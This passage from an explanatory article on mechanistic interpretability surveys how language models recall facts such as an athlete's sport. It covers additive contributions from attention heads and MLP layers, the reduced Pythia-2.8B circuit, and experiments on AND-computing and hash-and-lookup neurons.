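| Subject heads | 2.0 | **2.5** | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | **2.0** | 1.8 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | **2.2** | 1.0 |
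| MLP layers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | **1.6** |
| Total | **6.5** | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 |

"Basketball" does not have the highest score in any of the four rows. The subject heads' score is highest for "NBA", the relation heads' and mixed heads' scores for "games", and the MLP layers' score for "tennis". But "basketball" gets a reasonable score in every row, while each competitor scores low in at least one. If these were the only four words in the vocabulary, the totals would give "basketball" a probability of about 70%. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a lead of 1.4 over "games" makes "basketball" about four times as likely. This may be why models can slightly raise so many wrong answers and still produce the right one.

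Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions for calling a computation additive:

- Several components independently and directly raise the logit of the correct answer.
- The components differ in kind, meaning that they raise meaningfully different sets of words.
- Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some components would rank another answer first on their own.

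The second condition rules out a model that just has two copies of the same component. The researchers illustrate the idea with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to the logit for "false". The logit for "true" exceeds 1.5 only for multiples of 6, which neither part can identify alone.

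The conditions are needed because addition alone shows very little. Direct logit attribution produces a sum for any task, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. The claim about factual recall is that the terms in this sum are independent and different in kind. Attribution is good evidence that they differ in kind, but it can't establish independence, since a later component may depend on what an earlier one wrote. The patching of the relation heads is better evidence of independence.

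### How much each mechanism matters

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLP layers 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered that logit. They also don't measure how well each mechanism separates the right answer from the alternatives. Relation heads and MLP layers supply more than half of the logit but do little to distinguish France from Belgium, so that distinction must come mainly from subject heads and mixed heads.

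The researchers also removed each mechanism's direct path to the logits and measured the loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer becomes less likely. They removed only the direct path to avoid self-repair by later components. The loss rose for every mechanism in all eight relations they report, but by very different amounts:

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
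|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss only from 0.68 to about 0.79, which lowers the typical probability of the right sport from 51% to about 45%. The mixed heads evidently carry most of the information about the athlete in this relation, and seven of the ten heads that contributed most to the answer were mixed. So all four mechanisms exist for sports, but they are far from equally necessary.

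Both measurements cover direct effects only. They attribute the effect of having "basketball" in the vector at "Jordan" entirely to the heads that read the vector, and not to the early MLP layers that put it there. The logit shares also don't show components that work by changing another head's attention. The percentages therefore describe the last step before the answer and can't rank all the parts of the model that recall depends on.

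### Evidence from larger and newer models

Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the larger Pythia-6.9B when they looked at sports and countries. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the relation heads were less independent of the subject. One of them, L26H6, favoured "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens. The researchers suspected that other heads had already copied the sport to those tokens. When they blocked all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, L26H6 raised much the same set of sports for every athlete. In this model, information about the subject and the relation is partly combined before it reaches the last position. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

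A study of facts that change over time gives a stronger test of additivity. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 but Juventus for 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found that the year affects the answer by two routes. Information about the year can reach the subject's tokens, which changes the vector at the end of the name, or it can go directly to the last position.

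Niwa and colleagues blocked every later position from attending to the year, then reopened one route or both. In each setting, they measured how far the right answer's logit rose above that of an answer from another year. In three models, the gains from the separate routes added up to within 5% of the gain with both open. In the fourth, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the sum fell 7% short. The architecture does not guarantee this result, because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear and could have combined the routes differently. The two routes together accounted for 69–90% of the year's full effect, so some of the effect passes through other tokens.

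This supports the idea of separate contributions that add up, though the two routes for a year are not the same as the four mechanisms. Other results from the study count against parts of the original account. Niwa and colleagues changed the relation while keeping the subject and year, and found that different heads then read the subject. They picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation. Removing only what those heads took from the subject's last token changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of prompts. Removing contributions of matched size from random heads changed it in 8–12%.

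So in these models the relation strongly influences which heads read the subject, as the three-step account proposes. Chughtai and colleagues found little of this influence in Pythia-2.8B. The newer models are larger, and the facts are harder because a footballer has had several clubs and the model has to choose among them. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and the two studies also measured the effect differently.

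The role of the late MLP layers also looks different. When Niwa and colleagues inserted the signal that the last position had read from another year, it recovered 37–49% of the difference between the two answers' logits, but at most 1% if they held the MLP outputs at that position fixed. The MLP layers had turned information about the year into a preference for one club over another, which is more specific than raising every club. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which examines questions with several correct answers, comes closer to a direct challenge. It compares the late MLP outputs with and without attention from the last position to the subject. With that attention in place, the MLP layers raised the correct answers and lowered the subject's own name, so they evidently use information about the subject, at least for such questions.

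### Whether a sum of mechanisms is compact

In the additive pattern, some components raise the scores of answers associated with the subject, others raise those associated with the relation, and the right answer gets the highest total. This description is short, but predicting a model's answer also requires knowing which heads are involved for each relation, which answers each head raises and by how much. Of the ten most important heads for sports, two were subject heads, one was a relation head and seven were mixed. For countries, four were subject heads, two were relation heads and four were mixed.

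Some heads serve more than one relation, which makes the mechanism more compact. L13H31 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues examined which words it raised across 10,000 CounterFact prompts and concluded that it specialises in places and positions. They suggest that it may raise sports because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". L18H25 mostly raises words for transport and things people consume, yet it ranks eighth among the mixed heads for sports and countries, perhaps partly because "Golf" is a car as well as a sport.

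This kind of sharing makes the heads harder to describe. On prompts about athletes, L21H9 looks like a sport head. On the broader set, its top words included "stock", "beer", "coffee" and "gun", and the researchers labeled it "hedonism, wealth, sport, violence". A short label fits L21H9 only on a narrow range of prompts, and the same may be true of other heads in the account.

The number of heads involved probably also varies by relation. Popovič and Färber counted how many heads supply 95% of the signal that their linear probes use to identify a relation. The count differed between relations, and the probes were more precise where fewer heads carried the signal. For Llama 3.1 8B, a combined measure of precision and recall ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". The heads that the probes use may not match those that the model uses to recall the attribute.

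Attempts to find whole circuits have produced circuits much larger than ten heads. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models further on invented biographies and searched for the connections needed to recall the new facts. To keep more than 70% of the model's performance, they retained 8,000 connections in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 in Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They fixed the number of connections and didn't look for the smallest sufficient set, so these figures are upper limits on its size.

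Ou and colleagues also tracked the types of head in two GPT-2 models during this training. Heads that extract attributes from the subject were almost absent from the circuits at first and became more common, while the share of relation heads fell. Both shares then levelled off, and the share of mixed heads stayed about the same throughout. This is possibly because a model can predict a plausible city or university from the relation alone before it has learned anything about the person. If so, the balance between the mechanisms depends on how well the model has learned the facts, and percentages measured on famous athletes and landmarks might not hold for obscure ones.

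Subject heads also extract attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt, which is useful for research on lookup. If a head reads the sport from the vector at "Jordan" regardless of the relation, researchers can drop the relation and the rest of the prompt, and study only how the early layers map the name to the sport.

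## Reducing the recall of athletes' sports to a small part of one model

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this shortcut with Pythia-2.8B, which was also the main model Chughtai and colleagues studied. They wanted to find out how neurons store facts in superposition, so they needed one narrow kind of recall from which they could strip away everything except lookup. They replaced most of the model with a few simple operations and still got the right sport for most athletes. They could not simplify a stack of five MLP layers, and they largely failed to explain what its neurons do.

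### The athletes and the prompt

People's names are useful for studying lookup because unrelated people often share name tokens, as in "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith". Sports also provide many examples of each answer. The study used baseball, basketball and American football.

Each prompt started with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, the model gave significant probability to words like "his" and "her". The researchers chose golf so that the example wouldn't favour any of the three sports. They guess that the example raises the scores of all sports without changing the lookup.

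They began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, so the model's accuracy on this set is 100% by construction. The filter may also keep some athletes whose sport the model hasn't learned. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 such athletes, it would be right about 333 times, and a filter that checked only the answer would keep all 333. The 50% threshold removes low-probability guesses because it applies to the model's whole vocabulary, but a confident guess based on the sound or origin of a name could still pass. The filter also drops athletes whose sport the model recalls only weakly, so the results describe facts that this model recalls with some confidence.

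### From the answer back to the name

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, which replaces a component's output along one route through the model and leaves its other effects unchanged. In the prompt about the basketball player Tim Duncan, for each attention head and MLP layer at the last position, they substituted its output from a prompt about someone in another sport, such as the baseball player George Brett. They did this only where the output feeds directly into the logits, then measured how much of basketball's lead over baseball disappeared. Only a few components had a noticeable effect.

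The six heads with the largest effects mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise they attended to the start of the text or a line break, as heads often do when they contribute little to the output. Since these heads push the logits towards the right sport without further processing, the vector at the end of the name must already contain the sport.

One head, L16H20, matters more than the others. It is about halfway up the model's 32 layers, which are numbered from 0. When the researchers traced what the other five heads read at the name, much of it was L16H20's output. L16H20 therefore contributes in two places. At the end of the prompt, it reads the sport from the name and raises that sport's logit. At the last token of the name, it usually attends to that same token and strengthens the sport signal there, which the other heads read in later layers. Some of those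 heads are specialised. For example, L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players.

Since a head's transformation is fixed, the Google DeepMind team could build a linear probe directly from L16H20's weights and the model's output weights, with no training:

score(sport) = (h − h̄) · V · O · u(sport)

Here h is the vector at the last name token before layer 16, and h̄ is the average of such vectors. V and O are L16H20's matrices, and u(sport) is the part of the output matrix that gives the logit for that sport. The probe's answer is the sport with the highest score. Replacing all later computation with this probe lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%.

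Part of the small loss comes from always reading the final token of the name, because L16H20 attends to an earlier token for some athletes. The researchers suspect that a long name can identify a person before it ends, for instance by the fourth of five tokens.

For much of the project, the team had trained ordinary probes on the athletes' vectors, and these also worked well by layer 6. The probe from L16H20 is better evidence because it is harder to overfit and its directions come from a head that the model demonstrably uses. However, it accounts only for which sport the model chooses. The later heads mostly amplify the signal, which makes the model more confident without changing its choice, so the researchers measured accuracy instead of the usual loss.

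### From the tokens of the name to the sport

Applied at earlier layers, the same probe identified the sport correctly about 90% of the time by layer 6, and its accuracy had largely levelled off by about layer 8. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 also contribute a good deal to what L16H20 reads. Because the sport is already readable before these layers, the researchers think they boost an existing signal rather than look up the fact again.

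The team then removed the text before the name, giving the model only a start-of-text marker and a name, such as "George Brett", and applied the probe to the resulting vector. Accuracy fell a little. So the model looks up a sport when it reads an athlete's name, even if nothing in the text concerns sport. This agrees with the finding that subject heads extract "basketball" for Jordan when the requested fact is his country.

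Next the researchers removed attention from different layers. The model needs some attention to bring the first name to the surname's position, and removing it from layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for lookup. But accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages. The model has mostly finished gathering the tokens by the end of layer 1, and a stack of MLP layers can then do the lookup at a single position.

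Each of these cuts reduces accuracy somewhat, so the combined figures are more informative. With only the name as input and no varying attention after layer 1, the probe was right 85% of the time at layer 6. Including more MLP layers raised this to as much as 94%. Treating layer 6 as the end of the lookup is partly a matter of convenience, because accuracy rose fairly continuously as the researchers added layers, with smaller gains after about layer 5.

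The first two layers allow a further simplification. In most transformers, an MLP layer receives the output of the attention in its own layer. In Pythia, the two run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP layer, MLP 0, receives only the embedding of the current token. One could therefore replace it with a second embedding table without changing the model's behaviour. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with an average had little effect, lowering accuracy from 85% to 81% at layer 6 and from 94% to 90% at layer 15.

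For names of exactly two tokens, the researchers also fixed every attention weight in layers 0 and 1 at its average value. The vector that enters layer 2 then becomes a sum, apart from normalisation:

x = a(first name) + b(last name) + c

The vector b(last name) is the surname's embedding plus its MLP 0 output. The vector a(first name) is the same sum for the first name, transformed by the attention heads as they move it to the surname's position. The constant c comes from the marker at the start. Because a and b are different tables, "Duncan" as a first name and "Duncan" as a surname give different vectors, so the sum preserves the order of the names. Fixing the attention weights reduced accuracy only slightly beyond the loss from removing MLP 1.

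### Two small ends and a large middle

These accuracies show where the work happens:

| What determines the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| The whole model | 100%, because of the filter |
| The model up to layer 16, then the L16H20 probe | 98% |
| The name alone, MLP layers up to layer 15, then the probe | up to 94% |
| The name alone, MLP layers up to layer 6, then the probe | 85% |
| A trained linear probe on the summed tokens, before MLP layers 2–6 | about 50% |
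| Guessing among the three sports | 33% |

The 50% figure, from the third of Google DeepMind's posts, covers two-token names that the probe hadn't seen in training. It is above chance because some athletes have a distinctive first name or surname whose embedding already carries some information about the sport. On two-token names, the fully reduced circuit, which keeps MLP layers 2 to 6, reached 86%. Most of the model's ability to name the right sport therefore arises between the sum and the readout.

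A linear readout of the sum is limited because it gives each sport one score for the first name plus another for the surname. Suppose "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both score highly for basketball. Swapping the surnames doesn't change the total of the four parts, so "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" must score just as highly on average. A model that stores facts about particular people needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names, and in this circuit only the MLP layers can supply it.

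The readout is only three directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions, or 7,680 numbers, and it works for all 1,500 athletes. Token concatenation can be described as two table lookups and an addition, though the tables have an entry for every token. The five MLP layers between these two steps have about 10,000 neurons each and hold some 262 million weights in total, nearly a tenth of the model. These layers do far more than store sports. Nanda and colleagues expect that even a model of this size stores more than 50,000 facts. They acknowledge that their 1,500 facts are too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do, which is a weakness in their design.

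So the reduction greatly cuts the kinds of operation involved but only modestly cuts the number of neurons. As with causal tracing, that facts use the same layers doesn't imply that they use the same neurons.

A later test found that this circuit's accuracy depends on activity in the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, ran the circuit, including the heads that write to the output, inside the full model and replaced the activity on all other connections. When they used activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit's accuracy was 0%. This is below the 33% expected by chance because the other connections carried evidence for the wrong sport, which outweighed the circuit's contribution. Replacing the same activity with averages, which favour no particular athlete, gave a very different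 result.

Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original work, which aimed to find where lookup happens rather than list every connection involved. The documentation for their code, auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, also notes that the exact set of connections is somewhat ambiguous, and their test used three-token names. Still, the athlete circuit isn't faithful in the strict sense. The probe results show that five MLP layers are enough to make the sport readable, but not that information about the sport travels only through those layers and the six heads.

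### Names as multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues describe the early MLP layers as producing a multi-token embedding. A model's embedding table gives each token a vector. They argue that the early layers do the same for a name made of several tokens, and that a linear probe can recover the person's attributes from the resulting vector.

The early layers also have to determine which tokens belong together. These are the last two tokens in "On Friday, the athlete Michael Jordan" and the last three in "On her coronation, Queen Elizabeth II". The researchers guess that when two famous people share a name, the model either ignores the less famous one or produces a combined vector that later layers resolve using context.

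This is a narrower version of subject enrichment. Researchers already study what the vectors in an ordinary embedding table represent without expecting to explain how each entry came about. The team suggests treating early layers the same way and concentrating on how later layers use the vectors. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that a token table has about 50,000 possible inputs, while the early layers can receive any string of tokens. Calling the early layers a table is therefore useful only if the inputs are restricted to names the model has learned. Whether a better description exists depends on how memorised facts work in general.

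For some athletes, a model seems to need only part of the name to recall the sport. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability work, analysed the same kind of prompt using features, which are directions that an algorithm extracts from a model's activity. Some features that respond to the ends of names contributed significantly for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams" in "Serena Williams". The researchers suspected that the model links tennis to "Serena" alone, but links the sport to the full name in the other two cases. To check, they changed athletes' surnames to Smith. The model still gave the original sport for some athletes but not for others, and this difference exactly matched the behaviour of one of these features. A multi-token embedding can therefore get some of its attributes from a single token, as the 50% score of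 the probe on the summed tokens also suggests.

The evidence for the idea is detailed but covers only one relation in one model. The probe only has to choose among three sports, so it never has to rule out other sports, such as hockey, or words that aren't sports. The three sports are also common and have one-token names, which makes the readout easy to build. A relation such as a person's father has thousands of possible answers, few of them shared by several people, and linear maps already do badly on it. The team deliberately studied one case in depth and conjectures that recall of other facts about named entities works in a similar way. They don't expect the same of more complex recall, such as questions that require two facts in sequence.

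### Whether early layers work mainly on nearby tokens

If early layers mostly assemble names and words, distant text should have little effect on their output at any token, not just at the ends of athletes' names. The fifth post in the Google DeepMind series tests this broader hypothesis on ordinary text. The researchers took passages from the Pile, Pythia's training data, and recorded one token's vector at every layer. They then cut each passage down to that token and a few before it, at most ten or so tokens in total, and recorded the vectors again. If a layer uses only nearby text, its two vectors should be almost the same.

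They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The vectors in a layer tend to share a large component, which would make any two look similar, so the researchers first subtracted the layer's average vector.

With five tokens of context, similarity was highest in the earliest layers, fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, and then roughly levelled off until a small rise in the final layer. Even at layer 0, it was above 0.9 but often below 0.95. A cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% of one vector's squared length unexplained by the other (1 − 0.9²). Early layers depend mostly on nearby text, but they also use some information from further back.

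The early layers evidently use the few tokens before the current one. When the researchers also cut the passage down to the current token alone, similarity was much lower, even just after layer 0. This result rules out the explanation that each layer changes the vector only slightly, leaving early vectors mostly made up of the current token whatever the context.

Similarity varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of token. It was especially low for punctuation and for common words such as "and" and "of", and extremely high for other alphabetic tokens, which include names and fragments of words. The researchers guess, but didn't test, that a fragment like "ality" means little until the model has joined it to its neighbours, whereas the model can start processing a comma at once, which may involve summarising the whole clause.

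The multi-token embedding idea doesn't depend on the outcome, since early layers could build such embeddings while also doing other work. For names, the two sets of results agree fairly well. Adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made no substantial difference to the vector at "Jordan" either. For text in general, the division is much less sharp. Similarity falls through layers 0 to 10, which include the layers that look up athletes, so the model is already bringing in more distant text during lookup.

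## What the neurons that look up a sport do, and what stayed unexplained

The reduced circuit does not show how MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the summed vectors of an athlete's two names into a sport that the readout can extract. The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses about how the neurons in these layers do this: "single-step detokenization" and "hash and lookup." The evidence counted against the strong form of each, but the team thinks hash and lookup may be partly true.

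### Why lookup needs a logical AND

The layers have to produce "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not for every Michael or every Duncan. In logical terms they need an AND, because the first name has to be Michael and the surname has to be Jordan. A single neuron can compute this. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let m be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The neuron is then

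ReLU(m + j − 1)

For Michael Jordan the sum is 1 + 1 − 1, so the neuron outputs 1. For Michael Smith or Keith Jordan the sum is 0, and for Keith Smith it is −1, so the output is 0 in all three cases. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoother function close enough to ReLU to work as an AND in much the same way.

The difficulty comes when one neuron has to fire for two athletes. Its input is the sum of a part from the first name and a part from the surname, so swapping the two athletes' surnames leaves their combined input unchanged, as it does for a linear readout. If the neuron fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it also has to fire for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The Transformer Circuits Thread calls this the parallelogram constraint and gives an arithmetic example. A unit that reads two digits directly and fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 also has to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so a model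 can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

A model could avoid the problem by using a separate neuron for each athlete. Nanda and colleagues consider that highly inefficient for a model that stores so many facts, so they looked for schemes in which athletes share neurons.

### Many ANDs side by side

Detokenization means converting tokens into concepts, such as "Michael" and "Jordan" into the basketball player. In single-step detokenization, many neurons do this independently. Each neuron reads the name tokens directly, computes an AND for a set of athletes, and writes all the facts the model has stored about them. Each athlete activates many neurons, whose outputs add up.

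Suppose Michael Jordan activates three neurons. The first also responds to Babe Ruth, so it writes both "basketball" and "baseball". The second also responds to the football player Tom Brady and writes "basketball" and "football". The third also responds to George Brett and writes "basketball" and "baseball". Together they give basketball a score of 3, baseball 2 and football 1, so basketball scores highest even though every neuron also writes a wrong sport. Swapped names such as "Michael Ruth" also cause little trouble, because they may activate the neuron that Jordan shares with Ruth but not the other two.

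The researchers chose this hypothesis because it was the simplest they could think of that still involved a good deal of superposition. They tested three predictions that follow from it: a single MLP layer could do the job of all five, the same neurons would matter for every fact about an athlete, and the neurons that feed the readout would compute the AND themselves.

If the layers work side by side, cutting the connections between them should not hurt performance. For each pair of MLP layers, the Google DeepMind team replaced what the earlier layer passes to the later one with its average. They left unchanged what each layer passes to the attention heads that read the sport. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from MLP 2. The loss changed more than the accuracy, as expected when many components contribute to an answer, because removing one connection usually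 lowers the probability of the right answer without changing which answer ranks first.

Nanda later cited this result against a reader's suggestion that each layer repeats the same lookup and makes the model a little more confident, but it is fairly weak evidence. MLP 2 might apply the same simple change to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might depend on that change. Replacing MLP 2's output with an average would then disrupt the later layers even if MLP 2 computed nothing about particular athletes.

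### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

An AND on the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" is the same computation whether the model then recalls his sport or his draft year. If single neurons compute this AND and output everything the model has stored about Jordan, the neurons that matter for recalling one fact about him should also matter for recalling the others.

The researchers found nine facts about Jordan that the model could complete. One neuron at a time, they replaced each activation in MLPs 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" token with that neuron's average over all 1,500 athletes, and recorded how the log probability of the right answer changed for each fact. For each pair of facts, they then calculated how well a neuron's effect on one predicted its effect on the other.

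The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of Jordan's NBA draft (1984) and the year he played in the Olympics (1992). The researchers suspect this is because both answers are years, though they hadn't predicted it. They got similar results when they replaced each activation with its value on other athletes' names instead of its average, and scatter plots showed no relation that the correlations had missed.

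This is stronger evidence against single-step detokenization than the result of cutting connections, because it contradicts a central part of the hypothesis. If there are neurons that detokenize "Michael Jordan", they apparently write only some of his facts. The result also seems hard to reconcile with entity cells, the single early neurons that *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes as access points to an entity. However, the comparison covers only one athlete. Removing neurons one at a time can also mislead if others compensate, though the simple version of single-step detokenization rules that out because its neurons work independently.

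### Which neurons compute the AND

The remaining test concerns the neurons that write directly to what L16H20, the main head that reads the sport, picks up. These neurons might compute the AND themselves or just amplify one that earlier neurons have computed. To tell these apart, the researchers used a quantity they call non-linear excess. For the name Michael Jordan, it is

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

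where E is the average activation over all names of that kind. The last term is needed because a neuron's average activation is usually far from zero. The values below are invented, apart from the pattern that defines AND and OR.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Only Jordan matches | Only Michael matches | Neither matches | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
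| Linear (1 + 2m + 3j) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The linear neuron responds most to Michael Jordan, but its excess is 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0, because the response is the sum of what each name adds separately. A positive excess means the neuron responds to the combination itself.

For the real neurons, the researchers took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from their athletes and ran every combination. Each athlete then has one full match, about 100 names that share only the first name, about 100 that share only the surname, and about 10,000 that share neither.

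They then compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU. In the one-neuron AND gate, the input m + j − 1 is 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 if only one name matches and −1 if neither does, so its excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which raises the excess to 1, so the neuron has created the excess itself. A neuron that amplifies an AND from an earlier layer already has a positive excess in its input and adds little or none.

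The researchers kept only the neurons whose excess rose across the GELU. They counted a negative excess in the input as zero, because the GELU removed some neurons' negative excess by setting nearly all their outputs to zero, and they didn't want to count this as computing an AND. They then multiplied each remaining increase by the strength of the neuron's direct connection to L16H20, added up the results, and compared the sum with the total non-linear excess in the readout.

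If the neurons that feed the readout computed the ANDs themselves, the two figures should be about equal, but the median ratio across athletes was about 23%. Most of the response to the combination of names therefore seems to come from ANDs that earlier neurons computed and later ones passed on. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the lookup has meaningful intermediate steps.

They are also wary of the measure, because it is a difference between differences and setting it up took many subjective choices, including how to filter neurons and combine their effects. They report, without giving figures, that the result held up under other choices. GELU lets small negative values through, so a neuron might use that range to compute an AND that the measure misses. Attempts to correct for this still left the ratio far below 100%. Still, 23% is not negligible, and some neurons may well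 do part of the lookup in the way single-step detokenization describes.

### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The summed input is similar for athletes who share a first name, even though a shared first name is almost no evidence of a shared sport. If all the name vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the sums for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A hash function removes such similarity by turning similar inputs into dissimilar, random-looking outputs. The hash-and-lookup hypothesis is that the first few MLP layers do something like this to names, and that later layers map the scrambled name to its attributes.

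A "basketball neuron" could have input weights equal to the sum of the vectors for the players it should respond to, here Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Without hashing, the weights are Michael + Jordan + Tim + Duncan, so the input is 2 for each of the two players but also 2 for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If each full name instead has its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others, the input is 1 for the two players and 0 for the swapped names. Hashing would therefore supply the nearly perpendicular keys that a linear associative memory needs.

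The stored facts would all be in the lookup layers. Hashing doesn't depend on facts about athletes and should work equally well on any name. Different facts about Jordan wouldn't have to use the same neurons. One neuron could respond to the scrambled names of basketball players and another to those of people who played for a Chicago team. This is consistent with the low correlations between the nine facts, but single-step detokenization is not.

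The Google DeepMind team didn't expect the strong form of the hypothesis to hold. Even if a model's early layers began as a pure hash, further training would probably make the vectors for known people more prominent and distinct. They tested it anyway because they expected to learn from where it failed.

The hypothesis that early layers only hash the names before later layers look up the sport failed in two places. In the first experiment, researchers trained a probe on the vectors after each layer, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with ten random splits because the dataset was small enough to make the results noisy. If the early layers only hashed the names, the probe should predict the sport no better than it predicts chance features of the names, then improve abruptly once lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer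 to layer, so the early layers already add information about the sport. Accuracy did jump significantly between layers 4 and 5, so layer 5 may specialise somewhat in lookup.

In the second experiment, Nanda and colleagues combined all the single-token first names and surnames in the dataset and separated the names of known people from the rest. The MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names, whereas a pure hash would process both groups the same way. The difference appeared even in MLP 1, which the reduced circuit leaves out. They think MLP 1 helps later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and therefore whether there is a sport to extract. They treat the difference in size as weaker evidence than the probe results, because a hash could have a more efficient routine for common names.

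The evidence in favour comes from swapping surnames. The researchers averaged an MLP layer's outputs for two known athletes, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. They then averaged its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan and measured the distance between the two averages. If a layer is linear, the averages are identical. To put the distance on a scale, they divided it by the distance they got when they used two arbitrary unknown names in place of the swapped ones:

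score = |f(A) + f(B) − f(C) − f(D)| / |f(A) + f(B) − f(C′) − f(D′)|

Here f is the layer's output, A and B are the athletes, C and D are the swapped names, and C′ and D′ are the unrelated names. A score of 0 means the layer has kept the linear structure, and a score of 1 means that, on average, the swapped names are no closer to the athletes than the unrelated names are.

Most of the MLP layers scored 60–70%, and MLP 2 scored somewhat lower. Before MLP 2, the residual stream is exactly linear in the two names. It scored about 30% after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6, as the MLP layers' outputs accumulated.

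Any nonlinear layer breaks linear structure to some degree, so these scores would mean little without a baseline. When the researchers randomly shuffled the layers' weights and biases, the scores fell to 20–40%, so training evidently made the layers better at separating a full name from its parts. The scores hardly changed when the researchers swapped the surnames of unknown people, as one would expect of a hash that works on any name. But hashing requires more than breaking linear structure, and a layer might break that structure while also looking up facts.

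### Why partial hashing is hard to test

The researchers therefore turned to a weaker hypothesis, that the mechanism is mostly hash and lookup, but the hashing layers also carry some information about the sport, which later layers reinforce. Their evidence broadly supports this, but almost any result would fit it. A smooth rise in accuracy could mean that the early layers do some lookup as well as hashing, and a jump in layer 5 could mean that the lookup is more concentrated there.

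One experiment at first seemed to get around the problem. If a later neuron looks up Babe Ruth's scrambled name, it should depend on something unique to Ruth's vector, but if the early layers have already computed "plays baseball", it should depend on something that all baseball players share. For each athlete, the researchers removed everything in the vector that any combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, which was about 60% of the dimensions. They fed the rest to a neuron that favours baseball players, and the neuron still separated baseball players from the others with a score of about 60%, where 50% is chance.

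One of the researchers was initially excited by this but later realised that it doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose each baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The other players' vectors are noisy too, so removing everything they can reproduce still leaves some of the shared direction in what looks like the unique part of the vector.

### The baseball neuron

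The neuron in that experiment was L5N6045 (number 6045 in layer 5), the clearest case of a single neuron with a recognisable role. It tends to activate more for baseball players than for other athletes. The Google DeepMind team measured a ROC AUC of 89.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen baseball player activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen other athlete.

The model also uses the neuron, which acts through L16H20 to raise the logit for "baseball" and lower the one for "football". Replacing the neuron's activation with an average increased the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284 and lowered the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero increased the loss to 0.559.

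The neuron partly amplifies a signal that is already there. Its input weights point partly in the same direction as its output (cosine similarity 0.456) and partly in the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball (0.22). When the researchers removed the output direction and two baseball directions from the neuron's input, its ROC AUC fell only to 83%, so it also detects baseball players in some other way.

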